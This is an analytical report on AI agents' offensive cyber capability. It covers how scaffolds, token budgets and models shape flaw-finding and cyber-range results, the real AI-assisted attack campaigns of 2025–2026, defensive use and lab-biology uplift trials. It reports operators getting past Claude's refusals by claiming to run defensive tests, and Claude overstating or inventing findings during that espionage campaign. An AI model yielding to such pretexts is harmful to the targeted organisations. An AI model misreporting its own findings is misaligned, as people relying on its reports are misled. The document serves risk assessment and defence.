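| Semgrep, Opus 4.6 | The whole file | Never the main finding, but right function named in 7 of 8 | Missed in 8 of 8 |
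| Vidoc Security, Opus 4.6 | The whole file, divided up by the agent | Found in 3 of 3 | Found in 3 of 3 |
| Vidoc Security, GPT-5.4 | The whole file, divided up by the agent | Found in 3 of 3 | Found in 0 of 3 |

The OpenBSD column gives some evidence that both the scaffold and the model matter. Opus 4.6 missed the flaw every time when it had to judge the whole file, but found it every time in a scaffold that divided the file up. GPT-5.4 never found it in that same scaffold. The samples are small, and eight failures prove little, since a model with a 10% chance per try would miss the flaw eight times in a row 43% of the time. The two companies also used different prompts and standards for success. Both chose the file in advance, whereas Anthropic's scaffold had to search the whole project.

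To answer the objection about hand-picked code, Fort, in *System Over Model*, built a simple scanner that puts every file in a project through a cheap model and then has the model review its own findings several times. On the file with the FreeBSD flaw, six models detected it in between one and three of three runs. The review stage helped with false alarms. The smallest model had wrongly flagged the repaired function in all three earlier runs, and now reported the old flaw in none. (That counts only reports of this particular flaw, so other false alarms in the same file don't affect it.)

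Fort then scanned about 35,000 FreeBSD files. Hundreds of candidates passed the automatic review, and he examined the 30 to 40 ranked highest with the help of coding assistants. Several were real, and one of FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed an unfixed bug. This is good evidence that a cheap model can search a large project usefully, but weaker evidence that the model is interchangeable, because the last step relied on human judgement and other AI tools. Fort expects that the scanner would miss most of the 15 flaws AISLE had earlier found in the encryption library OpenSSL, and he does not report that it found the OpenBSD flaw.

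Models differ much more clearly in writing exploits than in finding flaws. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits. The models Fort tested only described in text how an exploit might work, without tools or any way to test it. He accepts that exploitation may depend more on having a leading model, but argues that defenders have less need for exploits.

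AISLE's commercial system is a stronger competitor to Mythos than the cheap models in these tests. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort claims that it matches Mythos at finding flaws, though not at exploiting them. He counts three publicly credited flaws for each system in FreeBSD, and five for AISLE and one for Mythos in an OpenSSL release. A Mythos scan of the data-transfer program curl found one real vulnerability, of low severity. In the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an outside review of the dispute, Fort says that AISLE then found six more in the corrected code. The review cites Firefox as evidence in Mythos's favour, because Firefox's developers credited Mythos with 271 of the 423 security flaws they fixed in April.

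Such counts show that AISLE's system works, but not how much the scaffold contributes. They leave out how much each company spent, how long it searched and how many false reports its staff had to discard. Fort also says that AISLE can fine-tune the models it uses, so the model may have changed as well. A fair test would run Mythos and a cheap model in both companies' scaffolds, on the same unexamined projects and with the same budget, and repeat every combination. For now, the evidence suggests that restricting Mythos does little to stop people with cheaper models from finding the simpler flaws, but does deny them a real advantage in turning flaws into working exploits.

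## What do tests show about hacking ability?

Hacking is better suited to inference-time methods than most work is, because an agent can usually tell whether it has succeeded and because success can earn enough to pay for a lot of computing. Wei and colleagues make both points in their study of hacking agents. An agent can check that it has deciphered a message by reading it, or that it has broken into a database by opening records it couldn't open before. Companies pay bug bounties to people who report flaws, and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, brings criminals over a billion dollars a year. Someone who expects to earn $10,000 from a flaw can afford a thousand attempts at $5 each. Attackers can also reset many of these tasks, since they can often copy a program and work on the copy in private.

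Some parts of an attack don't fit this description well. An intruder can't easily tell whether anyone has noticed them, and an agent that reads source code and reports a flaw may be wrong, as the false alarms in the Mythos dispute showed. Capture-the-flag tasks avoid both problems because finding the hidden string proves success and nobody is watching for intruders. They therefore test the kind of hacking where extra compute should help most.

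### An open model and $36 of computing

Wei and colleagues studied how far someone with little money could improve a hacking agent without outside help. They used an open-weight model with 32 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested it on 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a contest for high-school students. In a single attempt of at most 20 turns, the agent solved 58% of the tasks on average. Using the equivalent of eight hours on one H100 GPU, which cost less than $36, the researchers raised its success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to a little over 81%.

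The researchers tested five methods: allowing more attempts, allowing more turns per attempt, having the model revise its instructions after a failure, having it redesign the scaffold's workflow, and self-training. Self-training fine-tunes the model on its own successful runs, so it changes the weights and is not an inference-time method. The headline gain came from revising the instructions, which worked best within the budget, so it doesn't depend on self-training.

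The 40% gain is also less surprising than it sounds, because the baseline allowed only one attempt. If every task had a 58% chance of success, a second attempt alone would raise the total to 82%. The tasks were not equally hard, so in practice it took more than one extra attempt. Still, the result mainly shows that a single-attempt score underestimates what an attacker can do when a task can be reset and retried. Preparation, such as self-training or a better workflow, also helps an attacker who gets only one chance, but it used much more compute than retrying did, relative to the gain.

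Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on just 33 successful runs, and it improved on tasks it had not seen. When they trained it for twice as long on the same runs, it did better on its first attempts at the practice tasks, but its attempts became more alike, so it gained less from making several attempts.

### Budgets of tens of millions of tokens

High-school contest tasks are short. Harder ones can take an agent hours, but most evaluators stop it long before that to save money. In March 2026, AISI and the security-testing company Irregular measured how much those limits understate agents' abilities. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns on its own tasks. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve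 another 8% or so of AISI's tasks.

At the 50-million limit, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. McFadyen and colleagues analysed a version of this suite with 71 tasks. Five attempts at each task would cost roughly $3,600 per model. An attacker interested in only one target would pay only a small fraction of that.

Success rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

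The older and newer models ran in the same type of scaffold, and the newer ones gained more from long runs, so the ability to use a large budget seems to depend partly on the model. AISI says it cannot separate the contributions of scaffold and model precisely. Feedback is another thing the data can't isolate. In the hacking runs that McFadyen and colleagues reused, the agent always learned whether it had completed the task, so there is no version without feedback to compare. (This matters less in hacking than in medicine, because a captured flag is usually recognisable as one.)

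Extra budget may do less for some defensive work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, with BOTS v1, in which agents investigate a past intrusion. Success rose with spending on Cybench, but more spending brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, where Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score at a comparatively low cost. This is possibly because a wrong theory about an intrusion doesn't produce an error message. But defenders who search their own software for flaws get the same feedback as attackers, so this result isn't evidence that attackers gain more overall.

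Published scores often leave out the budget. A Cybench score without one, according to *CT0* (2026), measures the budget as much as the model.

### Cost per success

Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes.

Suppose tokens cost $1 per million and an evaluator makes 100 attempts at one hard task. Two succeed after 2 million tokens, 18 more after 10 million, and another 5 after 50 million. The other 75 reach the limit without succeeding.

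| Token limit per attempt | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 million | $200 | 2 | $100 |
| 10 million | $984 | 20 | $49 |
| 50 million | $4,184 | 25 | $167 |

As the limit on each attempt increases, the cost per success first falls, because fewer attempts stop just before they would have succeeded. It then rises, because most of the money goes to attempts that can no longer succeed. AISI and Irregular found this pattern in their own data on difficult challenges.

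In this example, an attacker who can reset the target does best by stopping each attempt at 10 million tokens and starting again, with an expected cost of $49 up to the first success. AISI suggests that evaluators also look for the token limit with the lowest expected cost, to avoid overspending. That makes sense for estimating what an attack costs, but less for estimating the most a model can do. The last five successes cost $640 each, and an evaluator who stopped at the cheapest limit would miss them. If a task always takes more than 10 million tokens, that evaluator would record it as impossible.

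The price of a run can be misleading by itself. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two models on tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so DeepSeek was cheaper per success as well as per run. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek. Neither model completed the attack, so it isn't known whether repeating the $1.19 run would ever produce a complete one.

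### Time horizons that depend on the budget

AISI also measures hacking ability by time horizon. It estimates how long an expert would need for each task in its capture-the-flag suite, fits a curve to a model's results, and reads off the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. The usual curve for this purpose is logistic, and one way to write it is

odds of success = 4 × (h / t)^b.

Here t is the time an expert needs, h is the 80% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 80%, which means odds of 4 to 1.

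In July 2026, AISI reported that the horizon at the frontier rises from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the token budget increases from 2.5 million to 50 million. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. A proportionally smaller change in the success rate can produce a jump this large. With b = 0.5, for example, a model's horizon moves from 2 hours to 14 if its success rate on two-hour tasks rises from 80% to 91%.

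The token budget also affects how fast progress appears. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. In February, AISI used the smaller budget to estimate that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper would double them about every 2.9 months.

But the 14-hour figure is very rough. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, describes a suite with only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of them 12 hours. Experts had timed themselves on only a few of those six. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in the test. Claude Mythos Preview also solved all six every time with only 2.5 million tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a 2-hour horizon at that budget. Presumably failures on shorter tasks pull the fitted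 curve down. In May, AISI wrote that success rates without the small token cap were too high to calculate a horizon. The direction of the July result is much more reliable than its size, because a tight token limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

### The Last Ones

A model that is good at separate tasks can't necessarily carry out a whole attack. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that did well on individual tasks but failed when they had to combine the tasks in sequence or recover from their own errors. Cyber ranges test whether a model can complete a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps, from a first foothold in a company's network to full control of it. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to finish it (an earlier estimate was 14).

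AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* varies the model and the token budget separately. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular skill from the operator. For Opus 4.6, a 59% rise would mean about 16 steps, which matches the average AISI later reported for it at the larger budget. Eighteen months of new models therefore increased the average nearly sixfold, compared with at most 1.6-fold from a tenfold larger budget. The steps differ a lot in difficulty, though. The best run in the paper completed 22 steps, which represented only about 6 of the 14 hours of expert work.

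In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. By May, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. The table also includes two other ranges: Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial plant, and Zero Energy, a newer simulated company network.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
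| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

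With ten runs each, the difference between 3 and 6 could easily be due to chance. The newer Mythos version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, because the April version failed there, getting stuck in the office computers before it reached the industrial equipment.

No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Someone testing Mythos Preview with 10 million would have concluded that it could not carry out the attack. Mythos was still improving at the 100 million limit, so its success rate of 3 in 10 may also be too low.

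The network was an easy target in other ways. AISI had put in weaknesses for the agent to find and started the agent inside the network. There were no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to, but that the test could not show whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended one.

### Zero Energy

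AISI spent five months building Zero Energy to be a harder test, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices, and AISI did not plant a way to break in.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

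Although twelve runs is a small sample, succeeding in all of them is a strong result. If the true success rate were below 78%, this would happen less than 5% of the time.

Both Astra models succeeded in every run the first time AISI tested them on the range, so their results there now differ only in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Because no run failed, the cost per success equals the average cost of a run.

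Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model more initial access than AISI intended.

Turning off the safeguards is right for measuring what a model can do, but the result doesn't apply to someone using the public version. The setup error is more of a problem, because Zero Energy was supposed to have no easy way in, and the extra access was a kind of shortcut. Real networks contain similar mistakes, so the result is still relevant to them, but it is weaker evidence about a correctly configured network. The lack of defenders probably matters most for a run that lasts 15 hours, because a security team would have that long to notice it.

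AISI considers the results consistent with the "Critical" cyber rating that OpenAI gave both Astra models. They are less direct evidence about inference-time methods, because the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is mainly a comparison of models and the published totals don't give a success rate at smaller budgets. A limit of $50 per run would have stopped nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks, so its success depended on letting the agent work for a long time. It is harder to say whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have succeeded with more time or lacked some ability that no budget could make up for.

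### Unknown flaws in real products

Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found several zero-days, flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about, including one in a widely used database system and one in a common browser. Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections, so an attacker would need another flaw to take over the browser in normal use.

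| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are not a reliable guide to what is difficult for an AI. Successful runs also cost substantially less with GPT-6 Astra, even when Irregular assumed the same price per token for both models. A buyer with a fixed budget would therefore get a higher success rate with GPT-6 Astra and could afford more attempts.

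Irregular adds that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, although it had a perfect record on Zero Energy, which AISI also made difficult to attack. The most likely explanation is that the two tests involve different problems. A company network has many machines, accounts and settings, and an attacker needs only one workable path through them. A single well-protected product may have no such path without a rare and difficult flaw. The extra starting access on Zero Energy may also have helped. "Hardened" covers a wide range of defences, so success against one doesn't show that a model can defeat the others.

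### Changing the scaffold, and adding defenders

AISI has varied the budget and the model separately, and has mostly kept the scaffold simple. This makes its scores comparable, but a skilled attacker might do better. The consultancy Booz Allen did change the scaffold in a test where 18 models tried to break into a live network. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos finished, but that a cheap harness then closed the gap. On Dhakal and colleagues' web-security exercises, by contrast, a newer model made a bigger difference than a specialised scaffold. These results are compatible if the weaker models in Booz Allen's test failed for a reason that software could fix, such as losing track of a long job. In that case, ranking models in one basic scaffold is a poor guide to which of them are dangerous.

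Tests can also give a model too much credit if the evaluator doesn't fully reset a target that another model has already attacked. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model that saved time and money by building on a different model's progress on the same system. RAND warns that attackers could benefit in a similar way when a real organisation cleans up only part of an earlier break-in.

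RAND also thinks capture-the-flag tests may be close to saturation and wants evaluations to include active defenders. Irregular's results suggest why defenders would make a difference. On its shorter exercises, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% success both in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion (avoiding detection), it scored 52%, compared with 51% for Sol. An attacker who is caught may lose access for good, so extra attempts help much less with evasion. Zero Energy did not test this skill.

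## Have these methods changed real attacks and real defence?

Agents have changed real attacks, even though real networks, unlike Zero Energy, may have people monitoring them. Officials in Britain and the United States report that agents make intrusions faster and cheaper and let the same people attack more organisations at once, though with familiar techniques. Defenders also find flaws much faster, but people still have to sort and repair them. Public evidence is weakest on how many of the break-ins would have happened without agents.

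### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The group had built its own scaffold, which divided the work among sub-agents and kept track of progress over several days. Claude is trained to refuse such work, but the operators got around this by claiming to work for security firms running defensive tests.

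Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to a break-in and the choice of which data to take. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work.

The estimate comes from the pace, volume and pattern of the activity, which reached several operations per second. This is good evidence that nobody was typing each instruction. It is weaker evidence of who contributed what, because a count of activity treats failed and successful attempts equally, and a few minutes spent choosing the right target may matter more than hours of scanning. An ordinary scanning program would also be credited with most of the work by this measure.

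The tools were mostly ordinary open-source security programs. The group's custom software connected them to the model, so this was a real attack that used tools and orchestration. But there is no comparison with the same group using its usual tools without Claude, or using Claude without the scaffold, so nobody can say how much Claude or the scaffold added.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as new discoveries. The operators had to check everything it claimed, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

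Outside researchers were sceptical of the report. It names no victims and gives no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other companies could look for in their records. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised this omission and thought existing defences would probably detect the open-source tools anyway. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he doubted that attackers could get so much more cooperation from AI models than everyone else does. Later accounts from Microsoft and CrowdStrike make the general pattern more credible, but the only source for the 80% to 90% figure is still Anthropic.

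### The attacks of autumn 2026

By late 2026, attackers no longer had to build such a scaffold themselves. Security agencies use the term "agentic offensive framework" for a scaffold that carries out an attack once an operator has set the goal. Many of these frameworks began as aids for authorised security testing. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), attackers adopted one called ARTEX within weeks of its release in July. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints an FBI alert from November, also describes a campaign against South Korean financial institutions. The table compares these cases with the 2025 operation.

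| Campaign | Reported reach | Reported success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Espionage with Claude Code (Anthropic) | About 30 organisations | A handful of intrusions |
| China-aligned group, through the supplier ConnectWise (The Hacker News, citing Microsoft) | Attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 customers' cloud accounts | Access to customers' systems, in several cases with high privileges in under three hours |
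| China-based group Vapor Panda (The Hacker News, citing CrowdStrike) | More than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries | Malware planted at nine |
| South Korean financial institutions (Hays Post) | Not stated | Personal information on about 67,000 people |

Vapor Panda planted malware at fewer than 5% of its targets. If an attacker will accept any victim, trying twenty organisations with a 5% chance at each gives a 64% chance of at least one success, the same as twenty attempts at a resettable task. Attacking many organisations therefore replaces some of the retries that a live network doesn't allow. It helps much less if the attacker needs to get into one particular ministry.

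On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*). The agency said that, compared with people working without them, the AI frameworks used in these attacks are quicker, search exhaustively, learn at once from failed attempts and cost little to run (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The frameworks exploit known weaknesses, using tools that were already available to a typical attacker. The NCSC post also reported that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later use (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

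This is fairly direct evidence about scaffolds, but it describes their effect in combination with models. The NCSC links the low cost to the frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. A framework without a capable model would do very little.

A week later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) came to much the same view in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). It states that the frameworks increase the speed of attacks, the number of organisations attacked and the variety of routes tried, but that attackers still use the same techniques and target the same vulnerabilities. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, found the same message in alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany.

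On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of campaigns that had targeted critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI.) The bureau describes "a broader shift" towards largely automated attacks. But it did not identify the agencies attacked or the people responsible, and it announced no arrests, as Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

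The US warnings also contain almost no numbers. CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents, but *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies they affected. The Hacker News notes that CISA did not distinguish attempted break-ins from successful ones. A search of internet records from June to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, but this figure cannot stand in for a count of attacks because security researchers and authorised testers also use ARTEX.

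Officials differ on whether the frameworks create new attackers. The FBI said in its November alert that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, told Computer Weekly that his greatest worry for now is new actors getting access to powerful capabilities. Yet state-linked groups ran three of the four campaigns in the table, and they presumably had skilled staff already, so the frameworks mostly saved them labour. Several confirmed intrusions by people with no record of such ability would be better evidence that the frameworks help beginners.

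### Defenders with the same methods

Defenders have used agents at a similar scale. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two UK government pilots helped find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities. In October, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, also patched more than a thousand. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that AI lets people find and fix flaws "faster than ever" (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Both totals mix serious flaws with trivial ones, so they measure activity better than they measure safety gained.

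AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* gives more detail about a single case. Over two weeks, its staff used several models to look for weaknesses in a separate copy of the institute's own research platform. They assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access, and compared three ways of working:

- a coding agent that only read the source code
- an autonomous agent, in a scaffold built for the purpose, that could test its ideas in the copied environment
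- a security researcher who directed a coding agent and approved each action.

Reading the source code was the easiest method to set up and produced the most reports marked "high" or "critical". Many of these reports overstated how serious a problem was, or described deliberate choices or problems that other parts of the system already prevented. Only the most experienced engineers could sort the reports reliably, so this method took the most human time.

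The other two methods both found a serious flaw that let an ordinary user reach other people's data by chaining five steps. One model found it using less than £150 of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This is only their judgement, but most reports include even less about what would have happened without the AI.

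Part of the advantage probably came from the agents' ability to test suspected flaws, which serves as a verifier. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the more conclusive methods also had more human preparation or supervision. But it fits the earlier evidence from the Mythos dispute, where cheap models flagged many things that were not flaws. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI*, an article on harness engineering, treats the scaffold as something a defender must design so that the model's ability is "controlled and usable". Both matter to a bank, because an uncontrolled agent could disrupt the systems it is testing, and a small security team can do little with a thousand unsorted warnings.

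AISI also tested whether its defences detected the autonomous agent. A basic commercial alert system flagged nothing, while a more advanced one caught some of the aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to use credentials. The NCSC describes attacks by current frameworks as "noisy" and therefore easy to detect, but AISI's result suggests that they are easy to detect only for organisations with good monitoring.

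### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders plausibly gain more from agents than attackers do. They can search the source code before release and test a private copy as often as they like. One repair also protects every user who installs it, whereas an attacker has to break into each victim separately. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces work with the NCSC, argues that organisations can keep an advantage if they use AI to harden systems, detect intrusions and respond automatically. The NCSC adds that standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

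The main objection is that finding a flaw does not repair it. *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities*, from New Zealand's NCSC, warns that discovery helps only organisations that can filter out false alarms, set priorities and fix underlying causes. Researchers could measure how well maintainers keep up by tracking all the flaws reported to them in one month and counting how many have a fix after 30, 90 and 180 days.

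A simple calculation shows why the delay matters. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each month of discovering a particular flaw for themselves. If the repair takes t months to reach users, the chance that attackers get there first is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^t.

The chance is 2% for a one-month delay and 22% for a one-year delay. If agents double the attackers' monthly chance to 4%, the one-year chance rises to 39%, and defenders must cut the delay to six months to bring it back to 22%. Finding the flaw sooner lets the repair start sooner, but every later step, including users installing the fix, still takes as long as before. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to put fewer systems on the internet and to patch within hours.

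Mistakes are also more serious for defenders. An attacker's agent that fails against one company wastes a few dollars, but a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's systems can hurt patients. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* (Chismon, 2026) that attackers mostly face technical problems, while defenders can't use AI in the same way. He expects AI to favour attackers, at least in the short term, because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on.

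The FBI nonetheless wants some responses to be automatic. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the bureau recommends having software revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems at once, and having staff review the decision afterwards. This is compatible with Chismon's caution if the automatic steps are simple and easy to reverse. Britain has a more ambitious plan. *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* (The Record) describes agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure.

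For now, whether attackers or defenders gain more seems to depend on who is defending. A company that maintains its own software, tests it with agents and releases repairs quickly may well be safer than before. An organisation that runs old software and takes months to update it faces faster attackers and gets little benefit when others find flaws. Officials worry most about the second group, because attackers can now search many organisations for weaknesses that nobody had bothered to exploit.

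### What would have happened without the agents?

In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported record rates of patching but no comparable rise in attacks. As late as 3 November, experts had not seen exploitation rise in step with the discovery of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated its "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks to September. The agency may have needed time to recognise the change, but both statements could also be true if attackers were using agents for jobs they would otherwise have done by hand.

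Suppose an agency records 10 AI-assisted break-ins one month and 60 a few months later. If total break-ins rose from 200 to 250 over the same period, agents may account for the 50 extra. If the total stayed at 200, most of the attackers newly using AI probably just changed tools, which saved them money but did not create more victims. The count of AI-assisted break-ins is the same in both cases. It also rises when investigators get better at recognising agents.

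Even a reliable increase in the total would not show how much the scaffold contributed. ARTEX appeared in July, but stronger and cheaper models came out around the same time. To separate the effects of scaffold and model, researchers would need to compare similar attackers who used the same model with and without a framework, and the same framework with older and newer models. They would also need a comparison with conventional automated tools, which could already scan thousands of organisations. Nobody can run that experiment on real victims, so the closest substitutes are tests on realistic cyber ranges with active defenders, and detailed records of real incidents, including failed attempts.

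Evidence about defence needs a comparison too. Repairing a thousand flaws prevents no break-ins if attackers would never have used them, and an ordinary review might have found some of them anyway. The useful measures are how long it takes to install a repair after a flaw is discovered and how many intrusions follow, compared between similar organisations with and without agents. Britain could collect this data as it extends its pilots across the public sector. If it chose at random which departments start first, those still waiting would provide the comparison.

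## Do these methods raise risk in biology, chemistry and fraud?

Extra attempts help hacking agents because a computer can check each one quickly and cheaply. An experiment with living cells or chemicals can take days, uses up materials and has to be done by hand, so extra attempts probably help less there. But much of a biology project happens on a computer. Agents can search the literature, run design software and plan experiments, and in several tests from 2025 and 2026 AI did such work as well as specialists or better. Fraud depends on persuading people, which researchers can measure directly. In all these fields, most studies test a model and its tools together, so they don't show how much the tools add.

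### Slow and noisy feedback

AISI suspects that extra compute helps less where feedback is "absent, delayed, or noisy", and HealthBench's flat curve is consistent with this. Laboratory feedback is usually both delayed and noisy.

An agent with a 5% success rate needs 59 attempts to be fairly sure of one success. Run one after another, these take about ten hours if each attempt lasts ten minutes, but more than a year if each is a week-long experiment. A laboratory can run experiments side by side, but each one needs its own materials and somebody's time.

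Noise makes each failure less informative. Suppose a plan has a 50% chance of being right, a wrong plan always fails, and a beginner who follows a right plan still fails 80% of the time through poor technique. After one failure, the chance that the plan is right falls only to 44% (0.4 / 0.9), so the beginner doesn't know whether to change the plan or practise more. But when a program fails a good test, the fault is nearly always in the program.

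Analysing existing data avoids the delay of running experiments, but the data are still noisy. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* describes a benchmark of real biological datasets on which current Claude models performed as well as human experts. The latest models also solved many problems that a panel of experts could not. The benchmark compares Claude with people, so it doesn't measure how much Claude's tools contributed.

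### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of AI help in a physical laboratory, held in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading AI models. Participants had eight weeks for five tasks that together represent the skills needed to produce a virus. They received safety training but no technical guidance. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

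Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, and did so about six days sooner. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

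The trial's results make a very large benefit from AI unlikely, but they can't distinguish a modest benefit from none. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. Partial progress is more informative, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

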